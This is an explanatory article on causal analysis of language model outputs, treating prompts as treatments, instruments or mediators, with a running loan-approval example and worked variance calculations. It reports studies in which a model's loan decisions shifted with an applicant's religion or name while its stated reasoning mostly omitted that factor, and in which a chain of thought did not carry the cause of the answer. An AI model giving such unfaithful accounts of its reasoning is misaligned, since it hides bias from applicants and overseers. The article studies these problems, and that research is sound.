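# Prompts as instrumental variables and mediators in the causal analysis of language model outputs

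## Causal terms and the parts of a language model run

Causal analysis of language model outputs is the study of what makes a model give one answer rather than another. A language model is a program that takes a text (the prompt) and writes a continuation. Researchers can easily run experiments by changing the prompt however they like, running the model again and comparing the results, but it is harder to interpret a difference in results. The changed words may be the cause under study, or only a way of shifting some other cause. The model often also writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer, and this text may carry the prompt's effect or merely accompany it. The terms for distinguishing these cases come from statistics and econometrics and are decades older than language models.

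In the example used throughout, a bank gives a model a loan application with the applicant's income, debts and credit score, and the model approves or rejects it. The prompt may also contain one extra sentence, which is either a fact about the applicant, such as a religious affiliation, or an instruction, such as a request to reason in at least ten steps.

The religious version is close to a real experiment. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in a sentence on religious affiliation. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other, although the finances were identical. Neither response mentioned religion. The rejection described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's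 creditworthiness.

### How a run unfolds

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token by lot and appends it to the text. Then it does the same again with the longer text. For a prompt $q$, a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $a$, the factorisation in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) comes to this (with the question and the instruction merged into $q$):

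$$p(c, a \mid q) = p(c \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, c)$$

The prompt appears in the second factor as well as the first. When the model writes its decision, it can draw directly on the application and the extra sentence as well as on the reasoning. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that each token can depend on any token to its left. The model's design therefore doesn't require the prompt's effect on the decision to pass through the reasoning.

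Chance comes in at the draw. If $z_w$ is the score of token $w$, its probability is

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, "approve" with a score of 2 and "reject" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the model approves in 73% of runs, at 0.5 in 88%, and at 2 in 62%. As the temperature approaches zero it always picks the higher score. (Hosted models can still vary a little at that setting, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests.) In a run with a chain of thought the draws also compound, since each token becomes part of what the model reads next. If chance puts "however" at the start of the third sentence, the reasoning may head towards a rejection that another run of the same prompt never comes near.

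An equivalent way to make the draw is to add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to every score and take the token with the highest total. All the randomness of the run is then in the added numbers, so fixing them gives the same text every time. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* to write a model as a set of equations.

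### Treatment, outcome and average effect

The treatment is the cause whose effect a study aims to measure. Here it is the extra sentence, with $D = 1$ if the prompt contains it and $D = 0$ if not. The outcome is what the study measures, with $Y = 1$ for approval and $Y = 0$ for rejection. A study can also use other outcomes. In a mortgage study with matched applications that differed only in the applicant's name, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, recorded both the decision and a margin, the model's score for approval minus its score for denial. The choice of outcome matters because the margin can shift without changing the decision.

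Each application has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, the decision with the sentence, and $Y(0)$, the decision without it. The effect on that application is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, and the average effect is the mean over all applications, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. This potential outcomes framework is usually credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. Its well-known problem is that nobody observes both outcomes for the same case, since a patient, for example, either takes a drug or does not.

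A language model can produce a decision under each condition, but each decision is randomly sampled. If a model approves an application in 62 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 55 of 100 without it, the estimated effect on that application is 7 percentage points, but a single pair of runs could show any combination of decisions. For the same reason, the flipped pair that Arcuschin and colleagues display is weak evidence on its own. They took one response per version, so some pairs would flip even if the sentence had no effect. But chance should flip about as many pairs in each direction. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of roughly 90 approvals. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million such studies. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision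 flipped.

### Confounders, graphs and interventions

The bank's records would be a poor substitute for such an experiment. Suppose loan officers write the prompts and add "the applicant has banked here for years" mostly for people with sound finances. In the records, approvals will be more common with the sentence than without it, even if the sentence doesn't affect the model's decisions. Financial strength is a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates a misleading association. *Unpacking the Instrumental Variables Approach*, by Grewal and Orhun, gives a commercial example in which a product's market potential drives both its advertising budget and its sales.

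A causal graph is a drawing of such claims, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The arrows never form a loop. The graph for the bank's records has arrows from finances to the sentence, from finances to the decision, and from the sentence to the decision. The last of these is the arrow in dispute.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(D = 1)$ for an intervention that sets $D$ to 1 from outside, whatever its value would otherwise have been, and his *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the total effect of a treatment in these terms. The intervention replaces the rule that used to produce $D$, so the graph loses the arrow from finances to the sentence and keeps the other two. The approval rate among prompts that happened to contain the sentence, $P(Y = 1 \mid D = 1)$, can therefore differ from the approval rate if every prompt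 contained it, $P(Y = 1 \mid do(D = 1))$. A researcher who tosses a coin for each application to decide whether to include the sentence is carrying out the intervention, and the plain difference in approval rates then estimates the average effect.

### Instruments and mediators

Sometimes researchers cannot set the cause of interest directly. Suppose they want to know whether longer reasoning makes the model stricter. The prompt can ask for ten steps, which is the assigned length, but the model may write more or fewer. The length it actually writes is the realised length, which may well be greater for awkward applications. The instruction can serve as an instrument for realised length if it meets three conditions. It must change the realised length, an effect called the first stage. It must share no cause with the decision, which the coin toss guarantees. And it must affect the decision only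 through length, which is the exclusion restriction.

The coin toss does not ensure that the exclusion restriction holds, because a request for ten steps may also make the model more cautious, regardless of how much it writes. Grewal and Orhun complain that marketing papers often confuse the exclusion restriction with the requirement of no shared cause, and they note that the first stage is the only assumption researchers can verify in the data.

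The classic account, *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996), deals with studies that assign a treatment at random but cannot make everyone comply. Its example uses the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate the effect of military service on mortality. The lottery set each man's priority for the draft but did not determine who served. In the loan example, the instruction corresponds to the lottery number, and realised length corresponds to military service. Under the paper's assumptions, the method recovers the average effect for compliers, the people whose treatment follows their assignment, as a ratio of two simpler effects. In the loan example, the compliers are the runs that are longer because of the instruction.

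A mediator is a variable on the path from treatment to outcome that carries some or all of the effect. With the religious sentence back in the prompt, the chain of thought is the natural candidate, because the sentence may change how the model writes about the debt ratio, and that writing may change the decision. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses it. For the loan, the direct effect is the change in the decision from adding the sentence while keeping the reasoning the model would have written without it. The indirect effect is the change from giving the model the reasoning it would have written with the sentence, while leaving the sentence itself out.

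### How a model differs from a human subject

In people these two quantities are hard to reach. Pearl points out that one would need to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated, and the only way to find out is to treat the patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. A language model does not have this problem. Each run can start from an empty context, so the same application can go through both conditions a thousand times and no run leaves a trace in the next. This also secures an assumption that, according to Grewal and Orhun, many marketing papers fail to consider: that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. (A product that remembers earlier conversations would break it, and so would putting both versions of an application into one conversation.)

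A researcher can also change the intermediate text directly, which is not possible with a loan officer's train of thought. For example, the researcher can save the chain of thought from a run whose prompt included the sentence, paste it after a prompt without the sentence, and let the model finish. Another option is to delete a step and see whether the decision changes.

Rerunning the model still does not show what one particular run would have produced under the other prompt, because each new run uses new random draws. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions from counterfactuals, and to generate a counterfactual they infer the noise behind the original text and reuse it. This requires an assumption about how the noise enters, because two mechanisms can produce the same results under every intervention but different counterfactuals. The distinction matters for claims about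 individual cases, such as that the sentence caused this applicant to be denied the loan, but not for average effects.

### Confounding that survives a randomised prompt

Randomly assigning prompts removes confounding of the prompt, so a researcher can estimate the effect of the sentence on the decision and on the chain of thought. The relationship between the chain of thought and the decision can still be confounded, because the researcher did not randomly assign the chain of thought.

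To see how large the problem is, suppose that half of the applications are clear-cut, half are borderline, and the length of the reasoning has no effect on the decision.

| Application | Share of runs with short reasoning | Approval rate, at any length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear-cut | 80% | 90% |
| Borderline | 20% | 40% |

Across all applications, the model approves 80% when its reasoning is short and 50% when it is long. This 30-point gap comes entirely from differences in the applications' difficulty. Randomising the extra sentence does not remove the gap, because both arms of the experiment contain the same mixture of applications.

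One way to fix this is to run the same application many times, so that difficulty cannot vary. This helps more with a model than with people, because the model's answer depends only on the prompt, the text of the chain of thought and fresh sampling noise. With the prompt fixed, the complete text therefore has no hidden common cause with the answer. But the complete text is hard to use as a variable, so in practice researchers use a summary of it, such as the number of steps or whether the reasoning mentions religion. The rest of the text can then confound the relationship between that summary and the answer. For example, an early sentence that calls the debts worrying can lead to both a longer chain and a rejection, so length will again appear to matter even if it has no effect.

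When a model reasons in writing, its reasoning and its answer have a further common cause across different applications, namely whatever the model computes internally while it reads the prompt. In a study by Tripathy and Buckmann, Google's Gemma-3-12B approved applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names at similar rates over 1,500 matched pairs. But the average difference between the two groups' activations (the numbers that each layer computes) grew from layer to layer, up to the next-to-last one. By adding a magnified copy of that difference back in at sensitive layers, the researchers could reverse nearly all decisions, though mainly in one direction. The result is not direct evidence about chains of thought, because the model could give only a one-letter decision with no reasoning before it, and magnifying the difference is an artificial intervention. It does show that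 internal states can hold information that can change a decision but does not show up in approval rates.

Fu and colleagues distinguish four possible causal graphs relating the instruction, chain of thought and answer. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a common-cause graph, the instruction affects the reasoning and the answer separately, so the reasoning only explains an answer the model would have given anyway. In a fully connected graph, the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. In the isolation graph, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer.

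In their tests on GPT-4, now an old model, different tasks fit different causal graphs. On addition problems, replacing the model's reasoning with random reasoning hardly changed its accuracy (99.8% to 99.4%), while suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction cut it to 82.6%, which is the pattern of a common cause. On multiplication, random reasoning cut accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0% and the suggestion did not lower it, which is the pattern of a causal chain. The researchers could not have distinguished these two cases by varying the instruction alone, so they had to replace the reasoning as well. Pearl states the general requirement that an experiment must randomise both the treatment and the mediator to estimate the outcome for each combination of the two.

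## Deciding whether the prompt is a treatment, an instrument or a mediator

Before running an experiment, a researcher should write the question as one sentence, "Does X change Y?", and then draw the causal graph. If X is part of the prompt, the prompt is the treatment. If X is something the model does, such as reasoning at length, the prompt can only shift it and is at best an instrument. If the question is how X changes Y, the graph also needs a mediator. An arrow should be left out only for a reason, because omitting it assumes that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

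### The loan study in four versions

To find out whether the religious sentence changes approvals, a researcher can decide by coin toss which prompts contain it and compare the approval rates. The difference includes any effect that runs through the reasoning and any that doesn't, so the researcher needs no instrument and no assumption about the reasoning. The same method works for an instruction when the question is about the instruction itself. A bank deciding whether to add "reason in at least ten steps" to its prompt wants to know how approvals differ with and without that line. Even if the model doesn't follow the instruction in half of the runs, this is still the difference the bank needs, because the model would fail to follow it just as often in daily use.

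If the question is whether longer reasoning makes the model stricter, the treatment is the realised length of the reasoning, which the researcher can't randomise without editing the text. In the causal graph, the instruction affects length, length affects the decision, and the application's difficulty affects both length and the decision. The exclusion restriction is the absence of an arrow directly from the instruction to the decision.

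It is easy to slide from the question about the instruction to the question about length. The experiments in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) aimed to establish that response length causes large models to lose accuracy. The researchers ran seven models on 115 problems where larger models tended to do worse than small ones. They used an ordinary prompt, a prompt that limited the response to 50 words (10 for reading comprehension), and a prompt that asked for the final answer only. Their test compares the large models' accuracy under the brief and the ordinary prompt, so it measures the effect of asking for brevity. It becomes evidence about length only if the word limit does nothing else, such as leading the model to treat the problem as an easy one. The researchers also recorded how long the responses were, so their data do contain the first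 stage that an instrumental analysis would need. (Some papers that mention both language models and instruments are about something else: Han (2024), in *Mining Causality*, uses a model to search for instruments for economic studies, which is a different activity.)

How much of the religious sentence's effect passes through the reasoning? The sentence is the treatment again and the chain of thought is a mediator. The graph keeps the arrow from the sentence straight to the decision, because the strength of that arrow is part of what the researcher wants to know. (If nobody had randomised the sentence, reasoning that carried its whole effect could instead support front-door adjustment, a way of removing hidden bias.)

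The reasoning may also need more than one node. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long stretch of thinking, then an explicit solution, then the answer. When Fu and colleagues put random content into the thinking on addition problems, accuracy only fell from 99.6% to 99.4%, but random content in the explicit solution cut it to 27.8%. They held the explicit solution fixed while they changed the thinking, so the thinking may still affect the answer through the solution. A study with a single node for "reasoning" could get either result, depending on which text the researcher edited.

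The prompt can be the mediator when people write it. Suppose the bank replaces its model with a newer one, and its loan officers start to write fuller prompts once they see how the new model responds. The change of model then affects decisions both directly and through the prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied this with image generators. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of prompts, and asked everyone to reproduce a target image in ten tries. People with plain DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of people with DALL-E 2, and their images scored 0.0164 higher on similarity to the target, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

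Jahani and colleagues then ran the prompts from the DALL-E 2 and plain DALL-E 3 groups on both models. The DALL-E 2 users' prompts gained 0.0084 when DALL-E 3 drew the images, which is the direct effect of the model. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts scored another 0.0079 higher on that model, which is the effect of the adapted prompts. The researchers therefore attribute about half of the total gain to each. But the split depends on which model draws the images. On DALL-E 2, the adapted prompts gained only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make prompting worth about an eighth of the total. Both figures are valid because the extra detail helps mainly when the model can use it, so a report should give both.

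In the group with automatic rewriting, GPT-4 changed people's prompts without their knowledge, and this reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%. Anyone testing a finished product should therefore check that the model receives the prompt as written.

| Question asked | Role of the prompt | Assumption needed | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the added sentence change approvals? | Treatment | Random assignment of the sentence | The difference in approval rates, with its uncertainty |
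| Does longer reasoning change approvals? | Instrument for realised length | Random assignment of the instruction, a real first stage, no path to the decision except length, and no runs that the instruction shortens | The instruction's effect on length, its effect on approvals, and their ratio as an effect for compliers |
| How much of the sentence's effect passes through the reasoning? | Treatment, with the chain of thought as mediator | No hidden common cause of reasoning and decision, or a fair way to set the reasoning | Total, direct and indirect effects, and which prompt stayed fixed for each |
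| How much of a new model's effect comes from users changing their prompts? | Mediator between model and output | Random assignment of the model, and prompts that work the same when replayed | Total effect, and the effect of the new prompts on each model |

### Why an instrument cannot have a measured direct effect

A researcher might hope to use one random change to the prompt twice: as an instrument, to learn what the reasoning does to the decision, and as a treatment, to learn how much of its effect bypasses the reasoning. The definitions rule this out. Let $D = 1$ if the prompt contains the instruction. Let $M(d)$ be the reasoning the model would write under $D = d$, and $Y(d, m)$ the decision under $D = d$ with reasoning $m$. The exclusion restriction is then

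$$Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) \quad \text{for every } m$$

The average direct effect compares the two prompts while the reasoning stays as it would be without the instruction:

$$E[\,Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))\,]$$

The restriction holds for every $m$, including $m = M(0)$, so the two terms are equal in every case and the direct effect is zero. This argument uses no data. A study that uses the instruction as an instrument assumes that the direct effect is zero, so it can't report "no direct effect" as a finding.

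An average direct effect of zero does not show that the treatment acts only through the mediator, because positive and negative direct effects can cancel. In *Testing Mechanisms*, Kwon and Roth (2024) therefore state the condition for each individual case, call it the "sharp null of full mediation", and derive tests for it. If it holds, and the treatment never moves the mediator in opposite directions for different cases, then a randomised treatment is a valid instrument for the mediator.

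To see what goes wrong in practice, suppose that the ten-step instruction adds 4 steps on average and lowers approvals by 8 percentage points. If every step has the same effect $\beta$ and the instruction has a direct effect $\gamma$, then

$$-8 = 4\beta + \gamma$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. An instrumental analysis sets $\gamma = 0$, which implies that each step lowers approvals by 2 points. But if the instruction also makes the model more cautious, and that alone lowers approvals by 6 points, each step lowers them by only half a point. If the caution lowers approvals by 12 points, each step raises them by 1 point. All three accounts fit the data equally well, and more runs would only make the estimates of 4 steps and 8 points more precise. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, make the same distinction between earlier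 studies that used a treatment as an instrument, which assumed no direct effect, and mediation analysis, which usually aims to measure that effect.

In the graphs of Fu and colleagues, an instruction can serve as an instrument for the reasoning in the causal chain but not in the fully connected graph. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of that study, reports a causal chain for GPT-3.5 Turbo on only two of six tasks. Those two are uncertain because the researchers removed an arrow whenever an effect was not statistically significant. In one of them, the FOLIO logic questions, a misleading hint lowered accuracy by 2.5 points while the reasoning stayed fixed. That drop was not significant with only 204 questions, but a drop of 1.7 points was significant on 600 questions from another logic set.

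One solution is to combine the randomised treatment with a separate randomised instrument for the mediator, a design considered in *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (Kim, 2022). In the loan study, we could randomise whether the prompt contains the religious sentence and, independently, whether it asks for ten steps. The exclusion restriction would then apply only to the request for ten steps, so the religious sentence could have a direct effect.

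Suppose the request adds 4 steps and lowers approvals by 4 points, both with and without the religious sentence, so each added step lowers approvals by 1 point. Suppose also that the religious sentence adds 2 steps and raises approvals by 3 points overall. Its indirect effect through length is then −2 points, so its direct effect must be +5. The direct effect here includes everything that does not pass through length, including anything the sentence does by changing the content of the reasoning.

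Kim shows that this calculation is right if the effects are the same in every case. If they vary, the instrument must never move the mediator in opposite directions in different cases, and even then the estimates may differ from the direct and indirect effects the researcher wanted. *Causal mediation with instrumental variables* (2021) finds that when the treatment also needs an instrument, adding one for the mediator changes who counts as a complier, and therefore what the study estimates.

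### Encouraging a change in the reasoning or forcing it

The ten-step request encourages the model to reason at greater length. The researcher could also force this change by editing the text. Imai and colleagues designed experiments of both kinds for human subjects, and most of their reasoning also applies to language models.

Encouragement lets the model write its own reasoning, but it requires the exclusion restriction. One of Imai and colleagues' examples is a study of whether news stories turn people against immigration by making them anxious. Researchers can't set a person's anxiety to a chosen level, but they can ask participants to write about an event that once made them anxious. The method fails if participants take the writing task as a hint that the study is about the bad side of immigration. Similarly, a request for ten steps could hint to the model that the application is difficult.

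Encouragement also reveals the effect only for compliers, and Imai and colleagues point out that who complies may depend on the form of encouragement. "Think carefully" and "write at least ten steps" may lengthen the reasoning on different applications, so two valid instruments can give different answers that are both correct. A request for exactly ten steps is worse, because it would also shorten runs that would otherwise have taken fourteen.

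Forcing the mediator sets its value exactly, so there is no first stage. It requires what Imai and colleagues call consistency, meaning that the outcome is the same whether the subject arrived at a value of the mediator or the experimenter imposed it. Consistency is certain for a model when the researcher pastes back, word for word, the reasoning that the model wrote for the same prompt, because the model then reads the same tokens and gives each answer the same probability.

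Consistency is much more doubtful for a summary such as length, because six steps can be stretched to ten in many ways. Padding them with restatements, for example, is not the same as adding four steps that the model generates itself. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) raises this problem for surveys in which some respondents receive a value of the mediator and others form their own. If the mediator is in effect a different thing in the two groups, their results are hard to combine.

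The size of a forced effect depends on the text the researcher inserts. In Bao and colleagues' multiplication test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 45.4% of the time with its own reasoning, 0% with random digits in the reasoning and 63.8% with a correct worked solution. The drop and the rise are both effects of "the reasoning", but the model would rarely write either inserted text itself, so it remains unclear whether an edited chain of thought is a fair test.

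Forcing can also mislead when the researcher studies each link separately. Researchers often show in one experiment that the sentence changes the reasoning, show in another that the reasoning changes the decision, and conclude that the sentence works through the reasoning. Imai and colleagues warn that this does not follow if effects differ between cases. Suppose that in half of the applications the sentence adds 4 steps and each step lowers approvals by 1 point, while in the other half it removes 2 steps and each step raises approvals by 3 points. On average, the sentence adds 1 step and a step raises approvals by 1 point. The researcher would conclude that the sentence raises approvals through longer reasoning, but its effect through length is −4 points in one half and −6 in the other.

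The remedy is to follow both links in the same case. In Imai and colleagues' crossover design, the researcher records the mediator while a subject goes through one condition, then holds it at that value while the same subject goes through the other. With people, the first round may influence the second. Fresh runs of a model can't affect one another, so a researcher can carry out this design directly by saving the reasoning produced under one version of the prompt and pasting it after the other version.

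Pasting one standard reasoning text into every application gives the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the religious sentence when the reasoning is fixed at a value the researcher chooses. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) warns that this quantity does not yield a proper indirect effect. Suppose the reasoning mentions the applicant's debts in half of the runs, with or without the religious sentence. The sentence raises approvals by 10 points in those runs and has no effect in the others, so its total effect is 5 points. If the standard text does not mention debts, the controlled direct effect is zero. Subtracting it from the total effect would then attribute all 5 points to a path through the reasoning, although the sentence never changed the reasoning.

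## Randomising prompts and estimating their effect

When the prompt is itself the treatment, the estimate is the difference between the approval rates with and without the religious sentence. Deciding which prompts to run is the hard part, because the difference is an average over those prompts.

### Setting up the comparison

The first step is to choose the questions, which here are the loan applications. If the conclusion is about the bank's ordinary business, they should be a random sample of the applications it ordinarily receives. A set of only borderline cases would probably exaggerate the effect, since one sentence can do little to change the decision on an application that the model approves 99% of the time.

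The researcher then writes matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the treatment. Because a model can process every application under both conditions, the two groups are identical, not just alike on average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing helps when comparing two models, and the same arithmetic applies to two prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can only detect differences of about 11 percentage points or more if the models solve about half of the problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

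Matching also removes confounders in the material. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose between two numbers, two names or two fictional cities. In randomly drawn pairs of numbers, multiples of ten won only 37% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. But randomly drawn numbers also differ in size and in the sum of their digits. In pairs that held the other features as constant as possible, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate 31% to 35% above the 50% baseline. (A matched pair doesn't stop the model from inferring other things from the treatment, which is a separate problem.)

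Each condition also needs several wordings. "The applicant attends a Baptist church" and "The applicant is a member of a Baptist church" are two wordings of one treatment, and the instruction to decide on the loan can vary too. Every wording should appear in a pair of prompts, one with the religious sentence and one without. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts two prompts as wordings of the same thing only if they share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Psychologists have long checked questionnaires in a similar way, and Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies their term, parallel-forms reliability, to the consistency of a model's scores across equivalent prompts.

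The researcher then presents every application in every wording under both conditions. If each wording were used with a different set of applications, the researcher could not tell whether a large effect came from the wording or from the applications.

The order of the options also matters. Blumer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first city listed 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so only 39% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to choose the first option more often when the prompt was phrased as a command. Listing "approve" first in half of the runs of each wording is therefore safer than balancing the positions only over the whole study.

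Each combination of application, wording and condition is a cell, and the model should run several times in each cell, each time in a fresh context. Running once at temperature zero is not a good substitute, because the model then gives its most probable answer. A sentence that moves the chance of approval from 49% to 51% appears to reverse the decision, while one that moves it from 55% to 95% appears to have no effect. Results can also still vary substantially at temperature zero. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy.

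The model version must stay fixed, because an update halfway through is a second treatment. On a hosted service, this means requesting a dated version instead of a name that always points to the newest one, and recording the temperature and other settings. Shuffling the calls also helps, because both conditions then run over the same hours. If all the runs with the sentence came on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, an overnight change to the service would look like an effect of religion.

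Finally, the researcher should settle the analysis before the main run, including the outcome, the list of wordings, the number of runs, the handling of unreadable answers and the smallest effect that would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two safeguards. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. In the loan study, the researcher would run the same prompt in two batches and put both through the full analysis. If the analysis finds effects more often than chance allows, something in the procedure is wrong. The second is a range, fixed in advance, within which a difference counts as negligible. Without one, a researcher who finds no significant effect can't tell whether the effect is negligible or the study was too small to detect a larger one.

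### What the average covers

Suppose there are $n$ applications, $k$ wordings and $m$ samples per cell. Let $Y^{(1)}_{iwr}$ and $Y^{(0)}_{iwr}$ be the decisions on application $i$ in wording $w$ on run $r$, with and without the religious sentence. The estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{nkm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{w=1}^{k}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\left(Y^{(1)}_{iwr} - Y^{(0)}_{iwr}\right)$$

Averaging over samples reduces the random variation from individual draws. Averaging over applications lets the result extend to other applications of the same kind, and averaging over wordings lets it extend to other wordings from the same pool. Researchers usually choose models deliberately, not at random from a population, so an average over five models describes only those five. Messing therefore treats the choice of model as fixed, and in the loan study it would be natural to report the effect for each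 model separately.

More samples from one wording can't show that a result holds for other wordings. If one wording happens to make the effect 5 points larger than usual, a million runs with it will only give a very precise estimate of the inflated effect. Wang similarly argues that running a model repeatedly on the same questions doesn't show how much the score would change on a different set.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

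$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) \approx \frac{t_Q^2}{n} + \frac{t_W^2}{k} + \frac{2s^2}{nkm}$$

Here $t_Q$ and $t_W$ are the standard deviations of the true effect across questions and across wordings, and $s^2$ is the variance of a single outcome within a cell. The 2 appears because each difference contains two noisy outcomes. The formula leaves out the question-by-wording interaction, so it doesn't account for a wording that strengthens the effect on some applications and weakens it on others. Messing's fuller model includes such a term, which shrinks as the number of items times the number of wordings grows.

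Suppose $t_Q = 0.30$, $t_W = 0.05$, $s^2 = 0.25$ (the largest possible value for a yes-or-no outcome) and $n = 400$. With ten wordings and five samples per cell, the three terms are 0.000225, 0.00025 and 0.000025, and the square root of their sum gives a standard error of about 0.022. With one wording and fifty samples per cell, the number of calls is the same, but the middle term rises to 0.0025 and the standard error to about 0.052.

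| Wordings | Samples per cell | Total calls | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 40,000 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 5 | 40,000 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 1 | 40,000 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.024 |

Ten wordings with one sample each are almost as good as ten with five, at a fifth of the cost. With only one wording, even an unlimited number of samples would leave the standard error at about 0.052. (The missing interaction matters little here. If its standard deviation were 0.20, it would add 0.00001 to the ten-wording variance of 0.0005.)

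A researcher who used only one wording could not detect this problem from the data, because a single wording gives no estimate of $t_W$. The usual calculation would omit the middle term and give a standard error of 0.016. An effect of 4 percentage points would then look well established, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, but with the correct standard error it is only 0.8. The smaller standard error is right for a claim only about that wording, which may be all a bank needs if it will only ever use one prompt.

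How the researcher computes the standard error also has to match the claim. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. For the same reason, treating the 20,000 matched differences in the ten-wording design as independent would be a serious mistake. But resampling only the applications keeps the same ten wordings every time, so the standard error still omits the middle term. To generalise to new wordings, the researcher has to resample the wordings as well, or fit a model with random effects for both applications and wordings. Even then, ten wordings give only a rough estimate of $t_W$.

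The benefit of repeated runs depends on what the study compares. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a code benchmark, so 59% to 95% of the variance in scores comes from stable differences between problems. At 0.59, unlimited reruns would cut the standard error of a model's score by about 23%, and at 0.95 by less than 3%. In a matched comparison, however, much of the effect of problem difficulty cancels out. Wang finds that the remaining noise in paired comparisons of models comes more often from the sampled answers than from the choice of questions, so reruns help more there. Messing advises running a small crossed pilot first to estimate the variance components, then deciding how to allocate the calls.

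### How much wording matters in practice

Blumer and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence that wording can make a measured preference appear or disappear. They had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 wordings. They tested each wording on 200 pairs of items in both orders, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per type of item. For each wording, they computed how often the tested model chose the item with a certain feature, such as a higher number or a name that starts with a vowel. All 21 preferences they examined in Gemini 2.5 Flash varied between wordings by more than chance would explain ($p < 0.001$).

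The most extreme wording asked which item the model "would put first". The model overwhelmingly chose the name that came first alphabetically, or the lower number. This is a reasonable answer to a different question, so the prompt arguably fails Messing's test and doesn't belong among the wordings. A researcher should remove such prompts before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to remove only the inconvenient ones. But "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was sometimes an outlier too, and nobody would have excluded that prompt in advance.

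Across 14 combinations of model and item type, wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variance. In two of these combinations, both with Gemini 3 Flash, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from sampling noise. The variances correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 to 10 percentage points between wordings, so the 5 points assumed in the example above are plausible. Most of the models were smaller, cheaper ones, and larger models may behave differently.

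Blumer and colleagues ran each cell only once, so their residual noise combines chance with any interaction between wording and pair. The problem is worse in studies that don't model chance at all, because sampling noise then ends up in the apparent effects of prompts and models, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns. That study took 100 samples from each of 12 models on each of 10 creative tasks, and found that sampling noise made up 11% of the variance in how original the answers were and 34% of the variance in how many ideas they contained. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its own estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

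Moral judgements can be just as sensitive. Lin describes an earlier experiment in which GPT models appeared to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed.

On other tasks, wording hardly matters. Messing found that four wordings of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and that wording explained 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. On a safety benchmark, the wording of the prompt for the judge, a second model that rates the answers, explained less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge explained 43.8%. The conventional standard errors in Messing's safety and ideology applications were still 53% to 70% too small, but adding more wordings would often have addressed the wrong source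 of error. If the loan study used a judge to classify the model's answers, researchers would need to examine the judge as carefully as the wordings.

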